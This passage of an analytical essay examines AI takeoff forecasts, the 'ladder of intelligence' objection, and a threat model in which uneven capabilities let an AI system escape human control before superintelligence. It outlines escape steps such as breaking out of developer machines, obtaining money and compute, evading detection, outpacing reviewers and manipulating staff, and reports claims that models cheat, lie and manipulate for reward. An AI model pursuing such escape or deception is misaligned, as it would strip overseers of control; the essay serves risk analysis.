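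Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher in the same discussion, made a similar point. Nuclear weapons relied on entirely new physics, which was a reason to expect a jump before anyone had done the detailed calculations, and he couldn't see anything comparable in AI. He added that people had been working on AI for sixty years and might already have found the easy improvements, and that a jump close to human level is a more specific prediction, and so less likely, than a jump at some point. He thought these considerations might lower Sempere's 24 percent to as little as 5 percent, before allowing for the chance that this whole way of reasoning is mistaken.

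The two men's underlying disagreement is about what intelligence is like. Someone who thinks general intelligence is different in kind from what today's networks do will find the bomb a good comparison and won't be swayed much by historical frequencies. For everyone else, the record makes a large jump in a broad measure of AI ability look unlikely, but not unlikely enough to ignore.

### Continuity without a speed limit

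Shah is also the first author of *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for making AGI safe. Its working assumption of gradualism, called approximate continuity, is that general AI capabilities won't make large jumps if inputs such as computing power and research effort increase relatively gradually. The plan explicitly doesn't assume any limit on how much progress can happen in a year.

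A formula makes the difference clearer. Let x be the combined inputs and C the resulting capability, so that C = f(x). The rate of progress in calendar time is then

dC/dt = f′(x) × dx/dt.

Approximate continuity is the claim that a small increase in inputs should not cause a large jump in capability. It places no limit on how fast the inputs grow. Suppose every tenfold increase in inputs adds 10 points to some measure of capability. If a tenfold increase takes two years, capability rises by 5 points a year. If automated research shortens that to one month, capability rises by 120 points a year. Developers who test their systems every 10 points would run the same number of tests in both cases, but they would have one month instead of two years to act on each result.

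Shah and colleagues consider this kind of acceleration plausible. They suggest that AI may have to take on more of the safety work, because people would have little time to notice problems and respond. They also plan to use AI systems to help people supervise AI that exceeds human ability.

Continuity matters to their plan because it lets them correct their safety methods by trial and error as models improve. They can prepare for what the next few increases in scale might bring and leave more powerful systems until later, so they don't need a method that would work on an arbitrarily capable AI system. If AI went in one step from current chatbots to a system that made all human economic activity obsolete, they think they would very likely have failed to foresee some major problem.

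They support the assumption by observing that AI progress has been nowhere near that discontinuous. This is decent evidence about the next, somewhat larger version of a familiar kind of model, but much weaker evidence about a new method, which could change f itself. Byrnes's scenario, in which a new algorithm makes an enormous difference with hardly any extra computing power or research, would completely violate the assumption.

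### A bet on school mathematics

Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding predictions on which they clearly disagreed. One of the few was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest in which the world's best school students attempt six very difficult problems. In late 2021, Christiano put the chance that an AI system could win a gold medal by 2025 at no more than 8 percent, while Yudkowsky put it at 16 percent or higher.

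In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Each model scored 35 out of 42 points, enough for a gold medal.

Yudkowsky's forecast was better, but the result is only weak evidence about takeoff. The gold medal was about twice as probable on Yudkowsky's view as on Christiano's, so someone who had thought the two views equally likely should now give Yudkowsky's a probability of about two-thirds. If there had been no gold medal, that person should have given Christiano's view a probability of only about 52 percent, because both men expected AI to fail.

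The way it happened also fits Christiano's view fairly well. In 2024, a Google DeepMind system had scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal. So a slightly worse version did come first, and developers had better ones a year later. Christiano's mistake was about how soon AI would reach this level. He has since said that the most obvious error in his AI predictions is that things have moved much faster than he expected.

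### A gradual takeover

Gradual progress isn't necessarily safe. In *Will AI see sudden progress?*, Grace (2018) wrote that AI systems or a small group of people could take over the world without a sudden jump in anything, though she thought a takeover was more likely with one. Christiano now considers an AI takeover a serious near-term risk.

Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI, on 9 September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated a 4 percent risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control within a year, and 15 percent within three years. He thought developers might fully automate AI research in several months to several years. He thought the six months after that could bring more progress in algorithms than the nearly ten years since researchers invented the Transformer, the design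 behind modern language models. He believed this would produce superintelligence, and that without better alignment methods people would permanently lose control of it.

Christiano went further in November, saying in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years. By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. He thought much of the risk came later in the three years, but that there was meaningful risk even in the first six to twelve months.

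These forecasts are for different events and depend on different conditions:

| When Christiano gave it | What he was forecasting | His estimate |
|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control within one year | 4 percent |
| September 2026 | The same within three years | 15 percent |
| November 2026 | AI takeover if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can | Something like a coin flip |
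| November 2026 | AI takeover within one year | Nearer 10 percent than 1 percent |
| November 2026 | Superintelligence within one year, if developers don't slow down | About one in three |

The last two figures come from a 16 November interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). Christiano was clearly more worried than in September, but the figures are too rough to support a precise 2.5-fold increase in his estimate for the next year. "Nearer 10 percent than 1 percent" is a rough answer, and he says that any such number is a subjective opinion with no quantitative model behind it.

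Christiano's expectations about timing have changed more over a longer period. In a 2023 interview with Patel, he gave a 15 percent chance by 2030, and 40 percent by 2040, of AI capable of building a Dyson sphere, a structure that would capture most of a star's energy. Superintelligence may be easier to reach than that, so the forecasts aren't directly comparable, but a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a single year is still a very different outlook.

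He seems to have been more concerned in November mainly because of evidence about speed. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in the second lecture he said he had raised his probability of sustained acceleration from 50 percent to about two-thirds in two months. He cited a Center for AI Safety test made up of freelance jobs that take people about ten hours. AI systems could do fewer than 2 percent of the jobs acceptably a year earlier and about 40 percent by the time of the lecture. He also claimed that AI had advanced further in mathematics during October than in the previous decade. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he was referring to hundreds of results from OpenAI and Anthropic systems in about a month.

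Mathematics may be an unusually favourable case. Christiano asks what would happen if machine learning advanced in the same way, and he thinks the two fields are similar. But according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he also acknowledges that machine learning is messier and more limited by a shortage of computing power. However, it receives much more investment.

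METR provides more direct evidence. Christiano says the available data are consistent with the pace of AI progress having roughly doubled over six to twelve months, though he describes the data on acceleration as low-confidence. Three METR researchers reached a similar conclusion after spending weeks at Anthropic examining private data, but Infobae reports that they couldn't publish the results. Christiano complained that companies hold the most important information. Outsiders therefore have to rely on METR's judgment for one of the main reasons he changed his mind.

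The structure of his argument has changed less. He still expects AI research to speed up as AI does more of it, and weaker versions of a danger to come before stronger ones. He says people are already in an escalating conflict with the AI systems they build. For example, he thinks the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face followed nearly the same course as an attempted takeover would, but on a smaller scale and without the ambition.

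Christiano's current forecasts fit awkwardly with his 2018 economic test. World output is nowhere near doubling in four years. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 and output then doubled in one year, there would have been no four-year doubling beforehand, and the takeoff would count as fast under that test. This could happen even if every AI model were only a little better than the last. The weaker versions would exist, as he predicted, but they wouldn't have had time to transform the economy.

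When there is little time between versions, it is also important that people can stop development. Constantin reports that Christiano wants AI companies to pause improvements to their training algorithms now, while their security is weak. If they waited to slow down, an adversary could steal their models or methods and race ahead, which would make stopping much harder. He estimates that fixing the security would take at least a few months, and perhaps six to twelve. He admits that few people share his view.

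Other forecasters disagree about how soon this will happen. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo gives more than 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, and Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. But they agree that the difference between their probabilities isn't huge, and that even a one-in-five chance requires a serious plan.

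## The objection that even progress is a just-so story

Forecasters who disagree by decades about when superintelligence will arrive often agree about how it will. They expect AI to pass the intelligence of a mouse, then a chimpanzee, then the "village idiot" and finally Einstein. In another version, AI develops from a preschooler into a researcher. The objection is that this is a just-so story, a neat account that nobody has tested.

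The phrase "just-so story" comes from Rudyard Kipling's *Just So Stories* (1902), in which the elephant has a long trunk because a crocodile once pulled its nose. In 1979 the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin accused their colleagues of seriously offering similar explanations. A biologist would think of a way a trait could have helped an animal's ancestors, and accept the story because it was plausible. If the story failed, the biologist would think of another. Such a story may be true, but being plausible isn't enough to show that it is.

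*Beware of non evidence based argumentation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the same complaint about writing on AI risk. Writers present a chain of events as likely because each event follows naturally from the last, even though an equally coherent story could always end differently.

### One scale for every mind

The technology writer Kevin Kelly, on his blog The Technium, says that people imagine intelligence as loudness, which grows until a superintelligence is a roar. He says this amounts to ranking minds on a ladder, and he calls that ladder mythical, like the one on which people ranked animals before Darwin. Biologists now draw a branching tree instead. Living mice aren't an earlier stage of humans, and they have a better sense of smell than we do.

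*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, lists the belief that narrow and general intelligence lie on one continuum as a fallacy. People described the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and the language model GPT-3 as steps towards general AI. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this the "first-step fallacy", and his brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. GPT-3 has turned out to be a better candidate for a first step than Deep Blue, since developers extended its method into today's language models, but nobody could have known this just from how impressive the two systems were.

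Some researchers do think a single scale can be made precise. Leibo, Dafoe and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, describe a "continuum of machine intelligence" that runs from AGI through superintelligence to a theoretical endpoint called Universal AI. Two of the co-authors, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, had proposed a measure of this kind in 2007:

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is an agent, μ is an environment it might face, and V is the total reward the agent can expect there. K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simpler environments count for more. Nobody can compute K in general, but in principle the formula gives every agent a single score.

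However, the score is a weighted sum, so it can hide uneven abilities. The formula defines a single scale, but it doesn't show that an AI system's abilities will rise together as its score rises.

### How wide is the human range?

Yudkowsky's ladder of intelligence supports a sudden takeoff. He argues that the step from an ordinary person to Einstein is tiny compared with the step from a mouse to a chimpanzee, by measures such as the number of neurons or the evolutionary work required, though people picture the two steps as about equal. Bostrom made the same contrast in *Superintelligence*. If they are right, AI might take a decade to get from mouse to chimpanzee and later go from ordinary person to Einstein in a day.

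Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, agrees that human brains are very similar but denies that AI would therefore cross the human range quickly. She imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, though some are very fast and others barely move. Someone is building their own car, which is still slower than all of them. Making a slow rocket car fast might take only an afternoon spent fixing a broken fuel tank, because the car already has nearly all of a fast one's design. The home-made car lacks most of that design, so making it equally fast might take two centuries.

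People might similarly differ in ability because some brains carry out a shared design better than others. Harmful mutations appear in every generation, and natural selection removes them. The balance between the two could produce a wide spread of ability no matter how hard the design was to improve. AI developers would then learn very little from the spread about how difficult their own work will be.

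A commenter asks whether computers might also go quickly from a poor version of a design to a good one. Grace replies that the best AI is by definition the best anyone has designed, and that with so much effort going into AI, it would be strange if developers had an excellent design but only broken copies that were easy to fix. Yudkowsky and Soares's suggestion that AI may lack one crucial piece describes almost exactly that situation. Grace's argument doesn't rule it out, but it means that the similarity of human brains is no evidence for it.

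The history of game-playing programs fits Grace's view better than Yudkowsky's. Chess programs took about fifty years to go from beating the worst human players to beating the best. As of September 2015, no Go program had beaten a professional in a fair game, and six months later AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. But Go programs had been improving fairly gradually before AlphaGo's large jump.

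Scott Alexander had found Yudkowsky's argument really convincing before he saw the evidence Grace had collected. In Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, he tries to explain why computers spend so long in the human range. He considers Grace's point about mutations, but thinks it doesn't explain why the gap between a mouse and an ordinary person isn't far larger than the gap between that person and Einstein. He then considers several other explanations.

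One explanation is that human brains are badly suited to games like chess. The brain does complicated calculations to catch a ball, yet most people can't multiply two two-digit numbers in their heads. Alexander compares this to a child who has a powerful computer that only runs Minecraft, and who has to build a calculator out of Minecraft blocks. The worst human players might then be close to the worst possible players, so even a weak program would start inside the human range. But driving uses abilities the brain evolved to have, and Alexander had the impression that self-driving cars had also stalled somewhere between the worst human drivers and the best.

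Another possibility is uneven ability. If a self-driving car is superhuman at some skills and poor at others, its average could stay in the human range for years even if no single skill did. Alexander believes this happens, but is surprised that the average would land in the human range so often. One good reason, suggested by a commenter, is that people only hold contests between humans and computers when both have a chance. Nobody holds contests in compiling spreadsheets, which computers would win, or in charming voters, which they would have lost.

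Finally, Alexander considers whether the human range might really be enormous. He imagines an IQ scale for all animals:

| | Imaginary score |
|---|---|
| Mouse | 10 |
| Chimpanzee | 20 |
| "Village idiot" | 50 |
| Ordinary person | 100 |
| Einstein | 200 |

If AI gains four points a year, it reaches the chimpanzee's level after five years and Einstein's 45 years after that. It spends more than 37 of those 45 years between the village idiot's level and Einstein's.

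The relative size of the steps between levels of intelligence depends on how they are measured. Alexander gives figures for the encephalization quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with its body size. Mice score 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger by ratio (a factor of five against three), but the step from chimpanzee to human is larger by subtraction (5 points against 2). Nothing in these figures shows which method is right, so they can't settle whether AI will move quickly from chimpanzee-level to human-level intelligence.

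Alexander's claim that human intelligence spans a wide range can support opposite forecasts. It suggests that steady progress would take a long time to cross that range. But if evolution got so far beyond chimpanzees in so little time, intelligence may be easy to scale up once the basic design works, just as a hydrogen bomb can be made bigger by adding more hydrogen. Alexander doesn't claim to have settled the matter. His explanations are about as plausible as Yudkowsky's ladder, but they too are just-so stories until someone finds a way to test them.

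### School ages

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew the best-known recent ladder in *Situational Awareness* (2024). His chart shows the computing power behind AI models rising over time. Beside it, he rates GPT-2 as a preschooler, GPT-3 as an elementary schooler and GPT-4 as a smart high schooler. The line continues upwards to "Automated AI Researcher/Engineer?"

In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner, who works at a policy research centre at Georgetown University, calls Aschenbrenner's vertical axis her least favourite of all time. She gives an example of what it leaves out. Leading models in 2024 could answer about half the questions on a test of PhD-level science, but they struggled to say whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice. She thinks her three-year-old could probably do that within a year. Aschenbrenner's labels would put these models at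 graduate level on the first task and preschool level on the second.

People can measure or estimate computing power, but the school ages are Aschenbrenner's judgment. They also suggest more than the measurements support. A smart high schooler can usually learn a part-time job, remember yesterday's instructions and count crossing lines, so a reader may assume that GPT-4 could too. But AI doesn't have to learn things in the order children do. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests that AI might master calculus before it learns to drive.

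One defence of the chart is that the unevenness won't last, because once AI can do AI research, it could work on whatever it is still bad at. Toner accepts that this may be right. But the claim is a separate prediction, and the rising line on the chart is not evidence for it.

### Harmless stages and hidden switches

Gradualists rely on the ladder when they expect a long stage of roughly human-level AI that is too weak to be dangerous. *Why Science Fiction Scenarios of AI's Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues that a person's ability to do maths, reason or deceive grows gradually, and that AI's will too. The article admits that comparisons between human and machine learning can mislead, and this comparison may do so. A four-year-old who is learning to lie is also bad at maths, planning and computer security, but an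 AI system could already be excellent at all three while it is learning to deceive.

Not all gradualists make this assumption. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) says that current training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He doesn't think people have to wait until AI passes some level of human ability before they worry.

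Gradual improvement can also have abrupt effects. *AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress*, a LessWrong post, says that coding agents went from somewhat useful in February 2025 to revolutionising programming in November, once their skill and reliability passed a threshold. The exact dates are the post's judgment. If the post is right, the change was sudden for programmers, but it happened in one kind of work and didn't require AI to become superhuman at everything else.

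People who expect a sudden takeoff have the opposite problem when they assume a single general ability will switch on. The fission comparison on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* works because physicists know which single quantity decides whether the reaction runs away. Nobody has found such a quantity for intelligence, so the comparison shows how a jump could work but gives little reason to expect one.

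Grace suggests looking for a threshold by comparing animal species. If a trait is useless below a certain level, she would expect some species to have a lot of it and others none, as with flight. Intelligence seems to vary along a spectrum instead, though she says she may be wrong about that.

Yudkowsky doesn't think his conclusion depends on takeoff being sudden. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* cites a story he told the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris about someone raising a dragon in a city. Whether the dragon takes a day or a decade to grow up, it will eventually be able to burn the city down, and its owner will then have to rely on lessons learned when it couldn't.

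The dragon story illustrates well why slow growth isn't automatically safe, but in it the dragon's growth alone decides when everything changes. An AI system might want to take over long before or long after it became able to. If the desire came first, people could catch the system trying and study what went wrong. Shlegeris sees no strong argument that the two would arrive at about the same capability level. Yudkowsky replies that many things will change between the systems people can safely study and the ones they can't, and that people will fail to foresee some of those changes. This reply is stronger than the dragon story because it doesn't need a ladder.

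### When a ladder is a fair summary

The best defence of treating capability as a single ladder is that abilities may be strongly correlated. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which is why an IQ score is informative even though nobody's abilities are perfectly even. If AI models that are better at mathematics are nearly always better at programming, biology and planning, one number could summarise their abilities reasonably well. This is more likely if the improvements have a common cause, such as larger training runs that improve many abilities at once.

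But a strong correlation doesn't make progress even. Suppose four generations of a model have these scores, and a skilled person scores 80 on both tests:

| Generation | Hacking | Long-term planning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 10 |
| 2 | 60 | 30 |
| 3 | 80 | 50 |
| 4 | 100 | 70 |

The correlation is perfect, since a model's planning score is always its hacking score minus 30. Yet the third generation matches skilled people at hacking, while even the fourth doesn't match them at planning. One scale could rank these models correctly, but no single point on it would be "human level". Strong correlations would therefore justify using one index to follow progress, but not Aschenbrenner's school ages or the assumption that AI will pass the village idiot in every respect before it passes Einstein in any.

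### Putting the order in writing

Toner wants people to pay more attention to the order in which abilities arrive and the time between them. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests three to watch, namely sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. Forecasters could put their expectations for these and other abilities in writing beforehand, along with the tests they would accept. For example:

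| Story | A forecast that would test it | A result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Even progress | AI reaches expert level in all the listed abilities within one year | One ability gets there three years before another |
| A harmless human-level stage | No dangerous ability reaches expert level until AI has matched ordinary workers at most jobs for two years | AI becomes an expert hacker while it is still a poor office assistant |
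| A general ability that switches on | Most of the abilities jump together, by at least ten years of earlier progress | They arrive one at a time, each close to its previous trend |

Dates alone don't keep a forecast from being a just-so story. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, tells a detailed story about superintelligence with dates for its events. Gary Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, calls it a work of fiction and thinks it persuades more through narrative technique than through forecasting. In Jasmine Sun's interview *Daniel Kokotajlo*, Kokotajlo answers that the events were the writers' best guess at what would happen, and that Scott Alexander then rewrote the text several times to make it more entertaining. A lively style doesn't make a forecast wrong. But a long scenario contains many events, and if one comes late, its supporters can move the rest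 back and keep the story. Gould and Lewontin complained about much the same habit. Forecasters can prevent it by saying in advance which misses would make them abandon the story.

The order in which AI gains several abilities would be harder to predict by luck than a single date. Five abilities can arrive in 120 orders, so a random guess would have less than a 1 percent chance of being right. The forecast would need to include abilities whose order people dispute, because a forecaster would get little credit for predicting that AI will master calculus before folding laundry.

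## How uneven capability growth could lead to loss of control before superintelligence

If AI systems gain abilities in an unexpected order, the abilities that would help them escape human control might come early. A system could then be dangerous while still bad at many ordinary jobs.

Kaj Sotala set out an early version of this idea in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018). Earlier writers had mostly followed Bostrom in arguing that an AI system might become superintelligent, and that superintelligence would allow it to take over the world. Sotala pointed out that superintelligence matters here only because people assume it includes the abilities a takeover requires, which he called "crucial capabilities". A system with only those abilities would be just as threatening.

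Applied to loss of control, the argument runs as follows:

1. A system can escape correction if it has certain abilities at a high enough level, even if it lacks many others. Any group of abilities that would be enough is a *sufficient set*.
2. AI systems reach a high level in different abilities at widely different times.
3. At least one sufficient set contains none of the abilities that arrive last.
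4. So a system could have a complete sufficient set while it was still poor at much else, and before anyone built a superintelligence.
5. Some system in this position will have aims that conflict with what people want, and will use its abilities to avoid correction.
6. So people could lose control of AI before superintelligence.

The claim about aims is a separate premise, because the claims before it concern only what a system could do. An AI system might be able to escape but never try, just as most people who could rob their neighbours don't.

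Kelly and others object that minds can't be ranked on a single scale. Sotala thinks some critics are mistaken to conclude from this that nobody needs to worry about superintelligence, because an AI system would only need to be superintelligent in the dimensions that matter for a takeover. Sotala's full chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, says that crucial capabilities could emerge anywhere between narrow AI and superintelligence.

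### What would be enough

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, includes a similar idea in his definition of the systems that worry him. These systems outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, engineering, persuasion, or military and political strategy. They also make plans using a model of the world that is accurate enough to represent what they would gain from having power over people. A system could meet all these conditions and still be bad at other tasks, such as folding laundry or writing jokes.

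At a summit in India in February 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, said it had become meaningless to think of AGI reaching human level, because future systems would be "extremely stupid and weak in some ways and dangerous in the wrong hands" (Rediff, *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'*, 2026). If abilities stay this uneven, there may be no single moment when AGI arrives. Bengio thought AI might already have dangerous capabilities, and that scientists should test for them carefully.

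However, "in the wrong hands" refers to people misusing AI. A criminal who uses a chatbot to plan a cyberattack still controls the chatbot. Bengio's remarks support the claim that a system can be weak in some ways and still dangerous, but they don't show that people could lose control of such a system.

Sotala's examples have the same limitation. He focuses on the crucial capabilities of social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare because they could cause major damage. Causing damage and escaping correction may require different abilities. Suppose a system can design a deadly virus but can't copy itself to other computers or hide what it is doing. It could help someone kill millions of people, but its operators could still switch it off.

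Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* argues that narrow AI could help with biological weapons long before AGI exists, but that loss of control does depend on AGI. This is a serious objection to the claim about sufficient sets. To stay free, a system would have to escape its developer's computers, find money and computing power, avoid detection and keep going for months while people looked for weaknesses to exploit. A task this open-ended might require nearly every ability that AGI includes. Carlsmith acknowledges in a footnote that the general case for caution about highly intelligent agents may depend on AI automating more of human thought than his definition requires.

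But a system doesn't have to do everything itself. A dictator usually can't fly his own planes or repair his own phones, and he stays in power because other people do these things for him. An AI system could similarly make up for the abilities it lacked by paying people, deceiving them or using other software.

The level of ability a system would need also depends on the world's defences, as Sotala notes of biological warfare. In some positions, ordinary intelligence is enough. For example, anyone with the authority to launch a country's nuclear weapons could start a world war.

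People might give an AI system this kind of authority voluntarily. Sotala lists several reasons why a system's owners might set it free or put it in charge of a large company. They might want to make money or keep up with competitors, be criminals or terrorists, or believe that freeing it was morally right. They might also be confident that it was safe, or too desperate to care whether it was. A system could also be in charge while officially confined. If it only advised a company but had never been wrong, employees might not want to risk their jobs by going against its advice.

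The more people have already handed over, the fewer abilities a system needs. For example:

| What the system already has | What it would still need in order to escape correction |
|---|---|
| A sealed test computer | Ways to break out, get money and computers, avoid detection and plan for months |
| Internet access and a budget | Ways to avoid detection and plan for months |
| Day-to-day control of a company that can't run without it | A way to persuade the owners not to replace it |

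Transformer's objection is therefore strongest for a closely guarded system and much weaker for one that has a company's passwords and bank account and makes most of its decisions. Companies have a financial reason to give AI this much control before it is good at everything.

Developers might also leave out a dangerous ability on purpose. *The first AGI will be a buggy mess*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes that nobody wants an image generator to understand quantum mechanics in detail. It suggests that developers could similarly keep AI systems ignorant of a few key areas such as biochemistry, which would reduce the risk without eliminating it. An ability is easiest to leave out when few customers want it. Hacking would be harder to leave out, because customers will pay a lot for an AI that programs well, and a good programmer already knows much of what a hacker needs.

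### Ten abilities

A simple calculation shows how much the size of the sufficient set matters. Suppose an AI system will eventually gain ten abilities, and the date when each one reaches a high level follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of two years. Any one ability then has about a two-thirds chance of arriving within two years of the average date. Suppose also that the dates are independent, so one ability arriving early doesn't change the odds for the others.

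On average, the last of the ten abilities arrives 3.1 years after the average date. If a system needs three particular abilities to escape correction, the last of those arrives 1.7 years after the average date, so the system could escape about 1.4 years before it had all ten.

The general formula for the expected gap is

gap = σ × √(1 − ρ) × (e₁₀ − eₖ).

Here σ is the standard deviation, ρ is the correlation between any two dates, and k is the number of abilities in the set. The last of k independent dates is expected to fall eₖ standard deviations after the average, where eₖ is 0.85 for three dates, 1.49 for nine and 1.54 for ten. If the dates are independent and the set has three abilities, the gap is 2 × (1.54 − 0.85), or about 1.4 years.

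If the set contains nine abilities, the gap is only about 0.1 year, or five or six weeks. A correlation of 0.75 makes the square root equal to one half, so it halves every gap. The table also includes two cases in which more than one set would be enough:

| What escape requires | When the system first has it, compared with the average date | Gap before it has all ten | Gap if the correlation is 0.75 |
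|---|---|---|---|
| Nine particular abilities | 3.0 years after | 0.1 year | 0.05 year |
| Three particular abilities | 1.7 years after | 1.4 years | 0.7 year |
| Any one of three separate sets of three | 0.4 year after | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| Any three of the ten | 1.3 years before | 4.4 years | 2.2 years |

How much unevenness matters therefore depends on how many abilities escape requires. Two people who agree completely about how uneven AI is could still disagree about the time between the first system that can escape and the first that can do everything. Someone who thinks escape requires almost every ability should expect almost no gap, while someone who thinks three abilities are enough should expect more than a year.

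The number of alternative sets of capabilities matters too. Sotala calls his scenarios "disjunctive" because any one of them would be enough for a disaster. If a system could escape mainly by hacking, mainly by manipulating people, or mainly by making itself indispensable to a company, it would need only one of these sets, and it might acquire the first long before the others. The last row of the table is an extreme case that shouldn't be taken literally, since a system that was good at poetry, chess and translation wouldn't be hard to control.

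The gap also varies a lot around its average. With three particular abilities, there is a 30 percent chance that one of them is the last of the ten to arrive, which makes the gap zero. In the other 70 percent of cases, the gap averages about two years.

By the time a system has all three dangerous abilities, it will usually have most of the other seven too. Each of the seven has only a one-in-four chance of arriving after all three, so on average fewer than two are still missing. This is true however widely the arrival dates are spread, and even if they are all equally correlated. Unevenness alone therefore isn't enough to make a system dangerous while it is still poor at much else. That also requires either that several different sets of abilities would each be enough to make it dangerous, or that the dangerous abilities tend to arrive earlier than the rest.

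Some of these abilities may well come early. Hacking is relatively easy to train because a developer can automatically check whether an attempt to break into a test computer worked. Rediff reports that in one competition, an AI agent found 77 percent of the vulnerabilities in real software. But Hendrycks and others found that long-term memory was one of GPT-5's critical weaknesses, and a system would probably need it to carry out a plan lasting months. If every set of abilities sufficient to take control includes one that arrives last, there is no gap between AI being able to take control and superintelligence. The arrival of that last ability might then cause a jump, as Yudkowsky and Soares suggest when they say AI may lack one crucial piece.

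The abilities may also arrive close together, since one larger training run can improve many of them at once. If the correlation between their arrival dates were 0.96, the gap for three abilities would shrink from 1.4 years to about three months. Toner expects AI capabilities to remain extremely uneven, but how uneven they are has to be measured.

Finally, the gap is proportional to the spread of the dates. If automated research made everything happen twelve times as fast, the standard deviation would fall from two years to two months, and a gap of 1.4 years would shrink to about six weeks. The system could still escape before it had all ten abilities, but people would have much less time to notice.

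### Where control is weakest

An AI system's strong abilities might outgrow people's ability to oversee them while its weak abilities stayed easy to manage. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes this with a gap, G, equal to AI capability minus people's capacity for control, but warns against treating G as a measurement. Capability and control have no common scale, and converting both to scores between 0 and 1 wouldn't help, because half marks on a hacking test aren't equivalent to half of a company's planned safeguards. The paper also warns that a total score could hide inadequate protection in one critical place behind improvements elsewhere. Even a clear failure of control wouldn't by itself prove that a catastrophe would follow.

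This last warning is the most important one for uneven AI, and it suggests looking at each ability separately. In the following invented example, safeguards hold when their score is at least as high as the AI system's:

| | AI system's ability | Strength of the safeguards | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking into computers | 90 | 70 | +20 |
| Manipulating people | 50 | 60 | −10 |
| Carrying out a long plan | 20 | 70 | −50 |

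The system can already defeat the computer security, although the average gap of about −13 would suggest that the safeguards are comfortably ahead. If the system needs only that ability to escape correction, control has failed, but if it needs all three, the safeguards against the other two still protect people. To escape, the system needs a positive gap for every ability in at least one sufficient set.

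Oversight can fail even if the overseers are smarter than the system in most respects. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a reviewer needs usable evidence, enough time to assess it, the authority to intervene and a way to change the outcome. A system that is very good at one thing can leave reviewers without enough time. If it writes 10,000 lines of code an hour and a careful reviewer can read 200, a company needs 50 reviewers for every copy of the system. The company may check only a sample, and then even a system that plans poorly can write a harmful line that nobody reads.

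Safeguards can also fall behind because they take longer to update than the system itself. Suppose a developer releases a new version every two months but needs six months to test each one and improve its safeguards. By the time it finishes this work on one version, it will have released three more. This delay is harmless if the existing restrictions cover the changes, and the developer can always postpone a release. The delay is more dangerous when one ability has improved much faster than the rest, because the old tests may have focused on other abilities.

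The best reply is that people don't have to match an AI system's ability in order to restrict it. A system that can read a database but has no permission to change it won't gain that permission by getting better at database work. But restrictions make a system less useful, and they work only if it can't get around them. It might persuade an employee to make the change, or find a flaw in the software that enforces the rule. Strict permissions therefore protect well against a system with one strong ability, but less well against one that also has the abilities needed to get around them.

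### Misleading weaknesses

People judge one another's abilities partly by inferring one skill from another. Someone who can solve difficult equations can almost certainly add up a shopping bill. Mitchell (2026), in *Jagged Intelligence*, argues that such inferences often fail for AI, which can do excellent work on one problem and unexpectedly fail on a similar one. She quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thinks models generalise "dramatically worse than people" and considers this a fundamental problem.

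People may therefore dismiss a system that is dangerous. A manager who sees an AI assistant muddle a simple holiday booking may assume that it couldn't break into the company's payroll. That would be a reasonable guess about a human assistant. Sotala lists several reasons why people might release an AI system, and one is that they are confident it isn't capable enough to cause trouble.

People may also trust a system too much because of what it does well. Suppose an AI adviser has given a company 300 pieces of pricing advice, all of them correct. If its true error rate on pricing were 1 percent or more, the chance of a perfect record would be at most 5 percent. The company therefore has good reason to trust the adviser's next piece of pricing advice. But the company has learned very little about whether the adviser can judge a merger or a legal dispute, and even less about whether it would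 give honest advice on replacing itself.

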